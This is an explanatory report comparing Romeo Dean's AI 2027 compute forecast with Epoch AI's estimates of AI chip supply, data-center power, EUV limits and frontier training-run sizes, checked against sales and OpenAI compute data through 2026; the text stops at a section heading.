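# Romeo Dean's AI 2027 compute forecast compared with Epoch AI and other projections

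## What did Dean and Epoch AI forecast for chip supply, and how did they get their numbers?

Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* projects the world's AI computing power year by year to December 2027. Dean published it in April 2025 as a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI progress speeds up so sharply that one company has superintelligent systems by the end of 2027. The forecast covers how many AI chips the industry will make, who will own them, how the leading company will use its share, and how much electricity all this will take.

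Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, had published *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* eight months earlier, in August 2024. The computing power used to train the largest AI models had been growing about 4x a year. Epoch asked whether electricity, chip factories, training data and communication delays between chips would allow that growth to continue through 2030.

Dean forecasts what he expects to happen, while Epoch estimates how large a training run could get if someone chose to pay for it, and leaves open whether anyone will. If the industry builds far fewer chips than Dean projected, his forecast was wrong, but Epoch's estimate could still be right even if production falls below what it thought feasible, because companies may have been able to build more and chosen not to.

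Dean calls the first two parts of his forecast, on chip production and on who owns and uses the chips, uncertain but informed. He says they are broadly independent of the AI 2027 scenario, so readers can check the chip supply forecast without taking a view on the scenario. The other three parts cover how the leading company divides its computing power, how many copies of its AI it could run, and its training runs, finances and power use. Those parts depend much more on AI progress following the scenario and are closer to best guesses.

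### Units, and how an AI chip gets made

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, the format computers use for numbers with a fractional part. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 1e15 FLOPs per second at 16-bit precision. Dean and Epoch both count computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), so a chip 2.5 times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.5 H100e. H100e measures peak speed. The share of that peak that a real workload reaches is called utilization, and it is often 30 to 40% in training.

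The stock is all the AI chips in existence at a given date, and yearly production is what the industry adds in a year. The two can grow at different rates, which explains some of the apparent disagreement between Dean's forecast and later data.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes in more detail how AI chips are made. Companies such as Nvidia and Google design the chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the advanced ones. TSMC uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, a step called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes; deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older kind. The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that supplies data fast enough to avoid leaving the processor idle. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most HBM. Advanced packaging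 then joins the processor and memory into a single unit, mostly through a TSMC process called CoWoS.

Output grows only as fast as the slowest of these steps. In 2024 the bottlenecks were packaging and HBM, so both forecasts base their growth rates on them. Wafer supply was not a bottleneck. Dean estimates that AI chips used at most 3% of the capacity of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023, and Epoch calculated that the 2 million H100s expected for 2024 would use about 5% of the capacity of one of those lines. In March 2026, Epoch confirmed in its *Data Insights* that packaging and HBM had been the bottlenecks in 2025.

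### Dean's model

Dean splits growth into two factors: how much computing power each unit of chip area provides, and how much chip area the industry makes.

For performance per unit of silicon, Dean used Epoch's historical trend of 1.35x a year and checked it against Nvidia's plans. He expected Nvidia's Rubin chip, the standard model of 2027 in his forecast, to run at about 6e15 FLOP per second, six times the H100, but with about 2.4 times the silicon. Performance per unit of silicon would therefore rise 2.5x over three years, which is also about 1.35x a year.

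The second factor involves more judgement. TSMC had expanded its packaging capacity about 2.5x from 2023 to 2024 and planned to grow it 1.6x a year through 2026. HBM looked much the same, with a 2.5x expansion in 2024 and a projection from SK Hynix of 1.6x growth in demand. Dean thought both industries would beat those expectations and expand at 2x a year. He then divided by 1.2, because newer chips are harder to make: packaging methods change, production lines need refitting, and memory stacks go from 8 layers to 12 and 16. That leaves growth of about 1.65x a year in chip production. Altogether:

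1.35 × (2 ÷ 1.2) = 2.25x a year

Dean raises the suppliers' 1.6x to 2x, then lowers it almost back to 1.6x. Using TSMC's plan without either adjustment would have given nearly the same forecast.

| Dean's forecast | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of the average new chip (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chip area made in the year (in H100-sized chips) | 3M | 5.5M | 9M | 16M | 25M |
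| Yearly production (H100e) | 2M | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| Stock at the end of the year (H100e) | 4M | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the third. The entries for 2023 and 2024 are also estimates. For 2023, Dean started from 1.2M H100e shipped by Nvidia, assumed this was about 60% of the market, and got 2M for the world.

The scenario does affect one number in the table, the efficiency of the average chip in 2027. On the 1.35x trend, that chip would be 2.2 times as efficient as an H100. Dean uses 2.4 because he expects AI companies to be automating some of their chip design by then and producing a wave of chips specialized for running models. Using 2.2 would lower 2027 production only slightly, from 60M to 55M H100e.

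Dean's growth rate of 2.25x is close to the recent pace. Epoch AI estimates that total computing power from Nvidia chips alone has grown about 2.3x a year since 2019. Dean was in effect projecting that the existing pace would hold for three more years on a much larger base. He expects growth to slow after 2027, with wafer supply limiting growth in chip production to about 1.25x a year.

### Epoch's model, and a different 100 million

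Epoch's chip model has a similar structure. It starts with growth in the number of chips, which Epoch puts at 30% to 100% a year. The lower part of that range is based on TSMC's forecast that demand for AI servers would grow 50% a year. That forecast was for revenue, and investors expected TSMC to keep raising prices, so Epoch reduced it to about 35% growth in volume. For the same reason, Epoch reduced a projection of 70% a year from the chip designer AMD to about 60%. The upper part of the range is based on TSMC's recent expansions of CoWoS capacity, which had ranged from 30% to 100% a year. In 2024, TSMC was on course to increase that capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month to about 34,000.

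Epoch also projects that new chips will get 44% faster each year. Multiplying the two rates gives growth of 1.9x to 2.9x a year in the computing power of yearly production. Dean's 2.25x is close to the middle of that range. Epoch's 1.44x for chip speed may be higher than Dean's 1.35x partly because Dean excludes gains from making chips bigger.

Epoch then estimated how much of the world's stock one company could put into a single training run, a step that Dean's production model doesn't include. Google seemed to have the biggest share at the start of 2024, about 33%. Epoch assumed that a company would use 80% of its chips for training and the rest to serve existing models. That gives 26% of the world's stock, with a range of 16 to 40%. Epoch's median estimate for the largest possible run by 2030 is therefore 100M H100e, with an 80% interval of 20M to 400M.

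Dean's forecast also arrives at 100M H100e, and it is easy to take the two figures for an agreement. They measure different things. Dean's 100M is every AI chip in the world at the end of 2027, and it is a prediction. Epoch's 100M is what a single training run could use in 2030, and it is a feasibility estimate. (Epoch has yet another 100M, for the world output that manufacturers would need to reach by 2030 if training runs stayed on the 4x trend and one lab could get at most a fifth of production.)

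Comparing the two requires converting Epoch's figure into a world total, which neither Dean nor Epoch does. If 100M is 26% of the world stock, the whole stock is about 385M. This estimate is rough, since the ends of Epoch's range for the share would imply 250M or 625M.

Dean's projection stops in 2027, but it can be roughly extended using his expectations for later years. If chip production grows 1.25x a year and efficiency still improves 1.35x, yearly output grows about 1.7x. Output then rises from 60M in 2027 to about 101M in 2028, 171M in 2029 and 288M in 2030. Added to the stock of 100M at the end of 2027, and assuming no chips are retired, that gives about 370M at the end of 2029 and 660M at the end of 2030. This too is arithmetic on Dean's assumptions, not a forecast he made.

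If "by 2030" means the start of that year, Dean's path (370M H100e) nearly matches Epoch's median (385M). If it means the end of the year, Dean's path is about 1.7 times higher. Even then, a single run using 26% of Dean's total would have about 170M H100e, well inside Epoch's interval.

Dean's prediction can match or exceed Epoch's median estimate of what is feasible because that estimate is more like a forecast than a limit. Epoch described its supply estimates as conservative and took its growth rates from what manufacturers were planning and expecting, so 100M is roughly what one training run could use if the supply chain expands about as planned. Epoch also estimated something closer to a physical ceiling, in which TSMC gives all its advanced capacity to AI chips from 2024 until 2030. That scenario yields about ten times as much computing power, far more than Dean forecasts.

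### How far the two are independent

The similar growth rates are weaker confirmation than they would be if the two forecasts were independent. Dean uses Epoch's efficiency trend, and both forecasts rely on the same TSMC plan for packaging and the same SK Hynix projection for memory. If TSMC's plan had been badly off, both would have missed in the same direction. Dean also checked his estimates of how many chips the big companies held at the start of 2024 against the ranges in an appendix to Epoch's report, and noted that they fell in the middle. Epoch thanks Dean, Konstantin Pilz and David Schneider-Joseph in its report, and Dean also thanks Pilz and Schneider-Joseph.

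Dean and Epoch disagree, however, about the starting stock. Epoch estimated that the world had between 1.5M and 3.5M H100e at the beginning of 2024. Dean's estimate is 4M, above the top of that range, even though his estimates for individual companies fall in the middle of Epoch's. Epoch got its total by adding 0.5M to 1.6M actual H100s, 0.2M to 1M H100e of other graphics chips, and 0.4M to 1.4M H100e of Google's TPU chips. That sum reaches 4M only if all three are at the top of their ranges.

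### What Epoch has measured since

Epoch now keeps a database, *AI Chip Sales*, that estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei have each sold. The estimates are based mostly on revenue, prices and analysts' reports, and for Nvidia also on the company's statements about shipments. Most of the uncertainty intervals span a factor of about two. Epoch calculates H100e from 8-bit speed, while Dean uses a measure that adjusts for precision, but this usually makes little difference. A more important difference is that the database counts all chips delivered, whether or not anyone has switched them on, and never subtracts old ones.

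The table compares Dean's figures with Epoch AI's. Epoch's figures for 2023 and 2024 are sums of the quarterly medians in the January 2026 version of its data. Its figure for 2025 sales is the 2025 total from *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) minus the 2024 total.

| H100e | Dean: yearly production | Epoch: sales in the year | Dean: stock at year's end | Epoch: total sold by year's end |
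|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2M | 1.3M | 4M | 1.6M |
| 2024 | 5M | 5.3M | 8.5M | 6.9M |
| 2025 | 11M | about 13M | 18M | about 20M |

Dean put the total at 18M for the end of 2025, the first year he was properly forecasting. That is slightly below Epoch's estimate of chips sold by then, within about 10%, but above its estimates of chips running, because new chips take weeks or months to install. Epoch puts the number running at the end of 2025 at about 16M if chips enter use one quarter after sale, and about 12M if they take two quarters. Dean's figure is for "globally available" compute, which could mean chips sold or chips running.

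Dean's forecast for the end of 2025 came close to Epoch's estimate because two errors largely offset each other. He started with too many chips and then added too few. Dean had the stock roughly doubling in 2025, from 8.5M to 18M, while Epoch has it tripling from a starting point 2.4M lower. Part of the starting gap arises because Epoch's data leave out everything sold before 2022 and cover AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. Epoch thinks those three companies made up less than 10% of production in early 2024 and less before that, so they are unlikely to account for most of the gap.

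Yearly production is the better test of Dean's model, since that is what it projects, and he had the growth rate about right, though slightly low. His production grows 2.2x in 2025 and 2.3x in 2026. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Its January estimate was higher, at 3.3x a year, but that trend started in 2022 and so included the surge of 2023, when additions grew roughly sixfold. Epoch's 2024 model implied growth of 1.9x to 2.9x a year, and the measured 2.5x is toward the upper end of that range.

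Dean projected 40M H100e for the end of 2026. Epoch's total of 20M is for the end of 2025, so comparing them takes some extrapolation. About 4M H100e were sold in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly sales kept growing at 2.5x a year, the total sold would reach about 31M by the middle of 2026, 39M by the end of September and 49M by the end of December. In May, Epoch expected growth of 2x to 3x over the year, which amounts to 40M to 60M. A newer estimate on its *AI chips* page, from November, is that compute capacity grows 2.6x a year. Applying that rate to the 16M of September 2025 gives about 42M for September 2026.

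Dean's 40M therefore looks low for chips sold, by perhaps a fifth. If installation takes one or two quarters, the stock running at the end of 2026 would be between 31M and 39M, which would make his figure about right or a little high. The pattern was the same in 2025.

The evidence for 2027 is mixed. Epoch sees some evidence that growth in quarterly additions has been slowing since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had booked no sales of Rubin, the chip behind Dean's efficiency figure for 2027, by the end of its July quarter, and has only recently begun shipping it. Google's supply, however, was growing very quickly. Its partner Broadcom shipped about 2M H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second quarter and as much as Dean's estimate for the entire world in 2023. If about 49M H100e have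 been sold by the end of December 2026, reaching Dean's 100M a year later would take another 51M, or about 1.7 times the additions of 2026, whereas Dean forecast that production would grow 2.4x that year.

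## What will limit growth first, chips or electricity?

Dean and Epoch AI disagree about what will slow this growth first. Dean names packaging and HBM as the limits through 2027, and wafers after that. Electricity never limits growth in his model, because he projects how many chips the industry will make and then calculates how much power they will need. Epoch expected electricity to be the first constraint on training runs by 2030, with chip manufacturing second.

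Epoch also thought that electricity supply was easier to expand than chip production. Many companies build power plants, and the power industry has expanded by 100 GW before. In contrast, packaging lines already serve mostly AI chips, and new chip factories need huge investments and specialized workers. Epoch therefore ranked electricity as the first limit only on the assumption that nobody makes an unusual effort to supply more of it.

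Most figures below are for power capacity, the peak electrical power that data centers can draw, in gigawatts (GW). Average use is lower, often around half of capacity. One gigawatt is about the output of a nuclear reactor.

### Epoch's 30 GW for the United States

Epoch started with all US data centers, which used a little over 20 GW on average in 2024. A Virginia utility and several experts said data centers use 40 to 60% of their capacity on average, so Epoch estimated total capacity at about 40 GW. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers, counted 36 GW in North America at the end of 2023, with 48 GW planned for a year later. Those figures cover only computing equipment. Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50%, so Epoch's 40 GW may be somewhat low.

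Epoch assumed that total data center power capacity would grow 15% a year, in line with forecasts from Goldman Sachs and from EPRI, the US power industry's research institute. That gives about 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary data centers, growing 8% a year, would need about 60 GW. The remaining 30 GW is Epoch's central estimate for AI, ten times the 3 GW of AI data centers that SemiAnalysis counted at the end of 2023.

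The 30 GW is the difference between two larger numbers, so it depends heavily on the growth rate. Epoch considered anything from 10% to 30% a year achievable. With the other assumptions unchanged, 10% growth leaves about 11 GW for AI in 2030, 20% leaves about 60 GW, and 30% leaves more than 130 GW. SemiAnalysis had measured growth of about 20% a year from 2019 to 2023, and construction plans for 2024 and 2025 implied 32%. Epoch knew this but chose to be conservative and assumed no expansion beyond what utilities and independent analysts were forecasting.

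That choice makes electricity the first limit in Epoch's ranking. If one company could use 26% of the 30 GW for a training run, it would have about 8 GW. Epoch expected 2030 hardware to be about four times as power-efficient as the H100, so 8 GW would run roughly 19M H100e, far fewer than the 100M that chip supply would allow. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also treats power as the harder requirement. It finds that if trends continue, the industry can probably supply the chips and money for the leading AI supercomputer of 2030, but that machine would need 9 GW.

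Epoch argues that electricity is easier to expand because power plants cost much less than the chips they supply. A gas power plant costs about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with carbon capture, while the H100s that use a kilowatt cost about $17,000. A developer that paid for all its own power plants and fuel would add about 20% to its hardware costs, rising to 40% by 2030. Time is a harder problem than cost. Companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but new transmission lines take about ten, and new plants were waiting an average of five years for a grid connection.

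### Dean's 62 GW

Dean projects that AI data centers worldwide will need 15 GW in 2025, 29 GW in 2026 and 62 GW at the end of 2027. He places about 50 GW of the 2027 total in the US, around 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. His US figure is two-thirds higher than the 30 GW that Epoch, in its central estimate, expects to be available in 2030 if utilities expand as planned. Epoch's estimate is not a hard limit, so the two forecasts could both be right.

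Dean gets his totals from the number of chips and the power needed per H100e, which falls from 1.3 kW in 2023 to 0.55 kW in 2027. The 2023 figure is high because many chips then in use were older and less efficient than the H100. The 2027 figure comes from Nvidia's Rubin, which he expects to need about 3.3 kW and to be six times as fast as an H100.

Dean assumes 1.0 kW of power per H100, and Epoch assumes 1.7 kW. Nvidia rates the chip at 0.7 kW, so Dean allows 0.3 kW for the rest of the server, networking, cooling and power distribution, while Epoch allows 1 kW.

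### Why Dean's figure for 2025 was too low

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, close to New York State's peak demand. Dean had forecast half that much power, even though his count of 18M H100e was close to Epoch's 20M.

Epoch multiplied the rated power of each type of chip by the number sold, then multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover everything else in the data center. Like Dean's figure, the result is the peak power required for the whole facility, so a difference in definitions doesn't explain the gap. Timing doesn't explain it either, because even the 12M to 16M H100e already running by then would need 18 to 24 GW at Epoch's average power per chip.

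Nearly all of the gap comes from power per chip. Epoch's estimates work out to 1.5 kW per H100e and Dean's to 0.83 kW, a difference of 1.8x, while their chip numbers differ by only 1.1x. Their figures for a single H100 also differ by close to 1.8x, with Epoch's newer method giving 1.75 kW.

Epoch's multiplier is uncertain because it comes from a data center with one type of Nvidia server, and other facilities will differ. But dividing the 30 GW by 2.5 gives 12 GW for the chips alone, so Dean's 15 GW would leave only 3 GW for cooling and all other equipment. Even with a multiplier of 2, the total would be 24 GW.

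If Dean's power per chip is too low by the same factor in 2027, his 100M H100e would need about 110 GW, not 62 GW. Capacity may pass 62 GW a year earlier than he forecast. In its compute forecast, *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario about Europe's position in AI, cites Epoch's chip sales data as evidence that power capacity is currently growing about 2.2x a year. Starting from 30 GW, that rate gives about 66 GW for all chips sold by the end of 2026, more than twice the 29 GW Dean forecast for that date.

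### Whether electricity has been the limit so far

Dean expects the US to have four-fifths of the world's AI capacity in 2027. If it already had that share at the end of 2025, it had about 24 GW. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in March 2026 (*Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*) that the US would add roughly 20 GW during the year. That would bring the US to about 44 GW by the end of 2026, well past Epoch's central estimate of 30 GW for 2030. At the same four-fifths share, that implies a world total of about 55 GW, less than the 66 GW above but still nearly double Dean's forecast.

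Epoch had already raised its own estimate. According to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*, a later report by Epoch and EPRI found that US AI capacity could grow from about 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030.

Electricity has therefore proved easier to expand than Epoch's central case assumed, as Epoch had suggested it might, but it still causes delays. Semafor's *AI buildout reshapes global energy grids*, from June 2026, cites an analysis by the bank ING that US data centers are adding demand faster than the power network can meet it. A study summarized by Energy Central found that the US grid can support the projected growth, but that new transmission and generating capacity usually takes up to ten years. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* page lists more than 9 GW of planned capacity by 2029 for OpenAI's Stargate project, of which 0.3 GW was operating in April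 2026.

These delays have more effect on when companies can switch on their chips than on how many chips the industry makes. Epoch found that packaging and HBM limited chip production in 2025, while Patel describes power and data centers as a major bottleneck that the industry is only now moving past. Both accounts of that year can be true if manufacturers sold every chip they could make and some buyers then had to wait for a building or a power connection.

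Companies are also working around the grid. Patel says Google is paying deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029 and has bought an energy company. Wallstreetcn (2026), summarizing the same interview, reports his view that on-site sources such as fuel cells and modified aircraft engines will keep electricity from being the final limit.

### The EUV limit

Patel expects the main bottleneck to move back to chips, and by 2028 or 2029 to the EUV lithography machines that chip factories need. He argues that a chip factory takes two or three years to build, while a data center takes less than a year. Amazon has finished one in eight months. For a while the AI industry could grow by taking over capacity that had served phones and PCs, but Patel thinks that source has run out, now that Nvidia is the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix.

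ASML makes about 70 EUV machines a year. Patel expects 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by the end of the decade, even if ASML's suppliers expand aggressively. To convert machines into gigawatts, he estimates what it takes to fill a 1 GW data center with Rubin chips:

- TSMC needs about 55,000 wafers from its 3-nanometer process and 6,000 from its 5-nanometer process, and memory makers need about 170,000 wafers.
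- Each 3-nanometer wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, for 1.1M passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2M.
- A machine processes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, or roughly 590,000 passes a year.

Making one gigawatt of chips a year therefore takes about 3.5 machines. The industry already has 250 to 300 machines and should have about 700 by the end of the decade, enough to make 200 GW of new AI chips a year if they made nothing else. That 200 GW is yearly production, whereas Dean's 62 GW is the whole stock of AI chips.

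The EUV limit is too high to affect Dean's forecast for 2027. He expects the industry to make 60M H100e that year. At his figure for power per chip, these would draw 33 GW, and making them would take about 115 EUV machines. His power figure is low, and correcting it raises the totals to about 60 GW and 210 machines, roughly half of the 400 to 450 that should exist by then. Patel's argument is therefore consistent with Dean's ordering of the limits.

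The 3.5 machines needed for each gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, but a shortage of them could hold back a data center that costs about $50 billion. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out in the interview that TSMC had spent about $100 billion on factories and equipment over three years, and that Nvidia, using a small part of that capacity, was now earning $40 billion a quarter. Returns like these give chipmakers a strong reason to build faster.

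Dylan Patel says most companies in the chip supply chain don't believe the demand will last. They have lived through many booms and busts, and they keep telling SemiAnalysis that its forecasts are too high. The firms that make the light sources and optics for EUV machines haven't tried to expand on a large scale, which would take them a long time.

Epoch had looked at the same problem using TSMC's history. From 2014 to 2023, TSMC's capital spending grew 15% a year, but its wafer capacity grew only 8%. Epoch estimated that if spending growth rose to 50% a year, capacity could grow 27% a year, or 1.27x. Dean expects computing power to grow much faster, at 2.25x a year, but expects chip production to grow at a similar rate, 1.25x a year, after 2027.

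Patel's 200 GW is probably too low as a physical limit. For simplicity, he leaves out future improvements in the machines, although he says their capabilities, including speed, have more than doubled since the early models. Even if the limit in gigawatts held, computing power would still grow as chips became more efficient.

### Forecasts for 2030 and 2031

The AI Futures Project, the organization behind AI 2027, has lowered its 2025 forecast that worldwide AI capacity would reach 435 GW by 2030. An early draft of *Europe 2031* gives the revised figure as 300 GW. In the final version, from June 2026, Juijn and colleagues also expect slower growth than the 2025 forecast, mainly because of EUV lithography.

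The group's next scenario also suggests less computing power than Dean's 2025 assumptions do. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), including Dean, recommend delaying superintelligence through an international agreement. They don't present the plan as a prediction, but it has to assume how much computing power will exist when the agreement starts in 2029. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports that 0.001% of the world total around that time is about 2,800 H100e, which implies a total of about 280M. Extending Dean's 2025 assumptions to the end of 2029 gives about 370M.

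If the figures of 280M H100e and 300 GW are for about the same date, they imply 1.1 kW per H100e, twice what Dean used for 2027. The group may have corrected its estimates of both power per chip and chip supply. If so, it has cut its chip forecast by more than the drop from 435 GW to 300 GW suggests.

All the estimates in this table are for AI data centers only.

| Source | Region and date | Capacity | Kind of estimate |
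|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | World, end of 2025 | 30 GW | Power needed by chips sold |
| Dean | World, end of 2027 | 62 GW | Prediction |
| Dean | US, end of 2027 | 50 GW | Prediction |
| Epoch AI, August 2024 | US, 2030 | 30 GW | Feasibility, with no extra effort to expand |
| Epoch AI and EPRI | US, 2030 | over 50 GW | Projection of what AI could reach |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | World, 2030 | 435 GW | Prediction |
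| AI Futures Project, revised | World, 2030 | 300 GW | Prediction |
| Juijn and colleagues | World, 2031 | 370 GW | Prediction |

Juijn and colleagues expect growth to slow from about 2.2x a year now to 1.25x by 2031. They checked their forecast of 370 GW against Patel's numbers and found that the world's EUV machines could in theory produce 780 to 870 GW of AI chips from 2026 onwards, or 390 to 430 GW if AI gets half of the capacity. About 30 GW already existed at the start of 2026, so the forecast requires only about 340 GW of new chips, or 39 to 44% of what the machines could make. EUV capacity would cause the slowdown only if more than half of it went to phones, PCs and other products. AI's share of TSMC's advanced production has been rising, so assuming that AI gets half is cautious.

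Electricity could become the limit again at this scale. The early draft of *Europe 2031* reports that the AI Futures Project places 84% of AI capacity in the US at the end of the decade. 84% of 300 GW is about 250 GW, a fifth of current US generating capacity. Epoch thought that building much more than 100 GW of power for AI would take an unprecedented effort. US AI capacity has so far grown several times faster than in Epoch's central case, but from a small base, and it would have to grow by about another 200 GW between the end of 2026 and 2030.

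## How large will the largest training runs be?

The size of a training run depends on how many chips one company can get and how many of those it uses to train a single model, and Dean forecasts both. By late 2026, his figures for the leading company's computing power and spending had held up well, but publicly known training runs were far smaller than he had projected.

### How Dean gets from the world's chips to one model

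Dean expects the world's stock of AI computing power to grow 2.25x a year and the leading company's share of it to grow about 1.5x a year. The company's computing power would therefore grow about 3.4x a year, or 40-fold over the three years to December 2027. Its share would rise from about 5% to between 15% and 20%, because he expects leading AI companies to earn tens of billions of dollars a year and crowd out other users. He uses OpenAI as his example but says the projections could describe any of the top one to three companies.

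Through 2026, the company uses about 40% of its chips for training and about 30% to serve customers. Most of the rest produce synthetic data, which is text that existing models write to train new ones. In 2027, training's share falls to 20% and the share for research experiments rises to 35%, because by then AI systems do much of the research, and testing their ideas takes computing power.

Dean's largest run produces Agent-2, a fictional model in AI 2027 that trains from April 2026 to March 2027. The world has 38M H100e during that period, the leading company uses 14% of them, and 36% of its share goes to training:

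38M × 14% × 36% = 1.9M H100e

At 1e15 FLOP per second each, that many chips could perform 6e28 FLOP in a year. At about one-third utilization, they would perform 2e28 FLOP, roughly 1,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023.

This calculation counts all of the company's training compute for the year toward one model. That includes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training, in which methods such as reinforcement learning teach it to solve problems and carry out tasks. Dean expects post-training to take half of training compute in 2025, 60% in 2026 and at least 90% in 2027. Agent-3 and Agent-4 are further-trained versions of Agent-2, and each adds 1e28 FLOP to its total.

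The table sets Dean's predictions beside the trend in Epoch AI's 2024 report, in which the largest runs grow 4x a year.

| Model | Training ends | Dean: training compute so far (FLOP) | Epoch's trend at that date (FLOP) | Dean ÷ trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | May 2025 | 1e27 | 1.7e26 | 6 |
| Agent-1 | February 2026 | 4e27 | 5e26 | 8 |
| Agent-2 | March 2027 | 2e28 | 2e27 | 10 |
| Agent-3 | August 2027 | 3e28 | 4e27 | 8 |
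| Agent-4 | December 2027 | 4e28 | 6e27 | 7 |

### Why Dean is ten times above the trend

Epoch AI found that runs of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, roughly in line with growth of 4x a year. At that rate, the figure for 2024 would be about 5e25, which the table places in the middle of the year. This is slightly more than the 4e25 that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B that year. On this trend, a run the size of Agent-2 would come in late 2028, more than a year and a half after Dean's date.

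Post-training accounts for a factor of about 2.5 in the gap, because only around 40% of Agent-2's training compute would be pretraining, whereas models of Llama 3.1's generation used nearly all of theirs for it. The higher starting level accounts for another factor of three. If slightly more than half of Agent-0's 1e27 FLOP is pretraining, its pretraining compute is about three times the trend value for May 2025.

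Growth rates explain little of the remaining difference between the forecasts. From Agent-0 to Agent-2, Dean's totals grow about 5x a year, but the pretraining part grows only slightly faster than 4x. Some of that growth comes from longer training, since Agent-2 trains for about a year and the two models before it for about eight months each. Epoch assumed runs of two to nine months. It doubted that companies would train for more than a year, because algorithms keep improving and a long run can't easily adopt the new ones.

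Epoch AI later estimated that frontier training compute has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a range of 4x to 6x. Starting from the same 5e25, growth of 5x a year would give nearly 4e27 by March 2027. Dean's run would be about five times that size.

### What a run of that size needs

Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030. Its median chip supply of 100M H100e would support 9e29 FLOP, with a range of 1e29 to 5e30. Training data would allow between 6e28 and 2e32, depending on the quality of the available text and how much images, audio and video can add. The fourth constraint, which Epoch calls the latency wall, comes from the time each training step takes. Data has to pass through a model's layers in order, and companies can speed up training by processing more data per step only up to a point. Epoch estimated that this would limit the largest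 run to between 3e30 and 1e32 FLOP.

Dean's 4e28 for December 2027 is within the range for power, which runs from 2e28 to 2e30 for data centers spread across the US, but below the other three ranges.

Epoch calculated that a 2e29 FLOP training run in 2030 would need about 6 GW, within the 8 GW it thought one company could use. The run would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1's, which needed 27 MW. Epoch expected it to need only about 200 times as much power, because chips would be four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would double that efficiency, and the run would last three times as long.

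Dean's figure of 10 GW at the end of 2027 covers everything the leading company does. If a fifth of that goes to training, training Agent-4 would use about 2 GW, or between 3 and 4 GW after correcting for his low estimate of power per chip. Epoch thought a single campus could have 2 to 5 GW by 2030, so the leading company in Dean's forecast would need a site of that size several years earlier, or a way to train one model across several sites. Dean expected companies to spread their largest runs over two or three data centers.

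### OpenAI's computing power grew about as forecast

OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of the data centers it uses: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. To convert these figures into computing power, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes that each year's new capacity contains the same mix of chips that Nvidia sold, since OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips. It then applies the power needs of each type of server.

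The result is about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, up from 400,000 a year earlier. Epoch AI got a broadly similar number by dividing OpenAI's reported spending by plausible rental prices. Dean gave feedback on Epoch's analysis, but the main inputs come from OpenAI.

The table's end-of-2025 figures for Dean's leading company are 9% of his world totals, the share he uses for Agent-1's training period.

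| | Dean's leading company | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, end of 2024 | 460,000 H100e | about 400,000 H100e |
| Computing power, end of 2025 | 1.6M H100e | about 1.7M H100e |
| Power capacity, end of 2025 | 1.4 GW | 1.9 GW |
| Spending on compute, 2025 | $16 billion | $16 billion (reported) |
| Spending on compute, 2026 | $40 billion | about $50 billion (planned) |
| Power capacity, 2027 | 10 GW | "low double-digit" GW (OpenAI's internal forecast) |

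The exact match on spending is partly luck. A second table in Dean's forecast has $12.5 billion for 2025 and $30 billion for 2026, both of which would be too low. His estimate of computing power is still within about 10% of Epoch's. OpenAI has been growing at about 4x a year, slightly faster than he expected.

Dean was also right that the leading companies would take a growing share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and a smaller share a year earlier. Epoch cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each reach 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. It thinks this would mean another year of roughly 4x growth, which would take OpenAI to nearly 7 million H100 equivalents. Dean's figures imply about 6 million by then.

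His forecast for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was less accurate. Dean expected it to spend $30 billion on AI servers in 2025 and add 1.3M H100e to the 200,000 it had. Epoch estimates that xAI had 600,000 to 700,000 in total at the end of that year. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its entire first Colossus data center, with about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic.

Google DeepMind may have had more computing power than OpenAI in late 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it had between 1M and 2.5M H100e. The range is wide because nobody outside Google knows how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. Anthropic was well behind in 2025 but is growing faster. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's spending is growing 3x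 a year.

Revenue is ahead of Dean's forecast. He expected the leading company to reach $50 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and Anthropic was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May.

### The known training runs are much smaller

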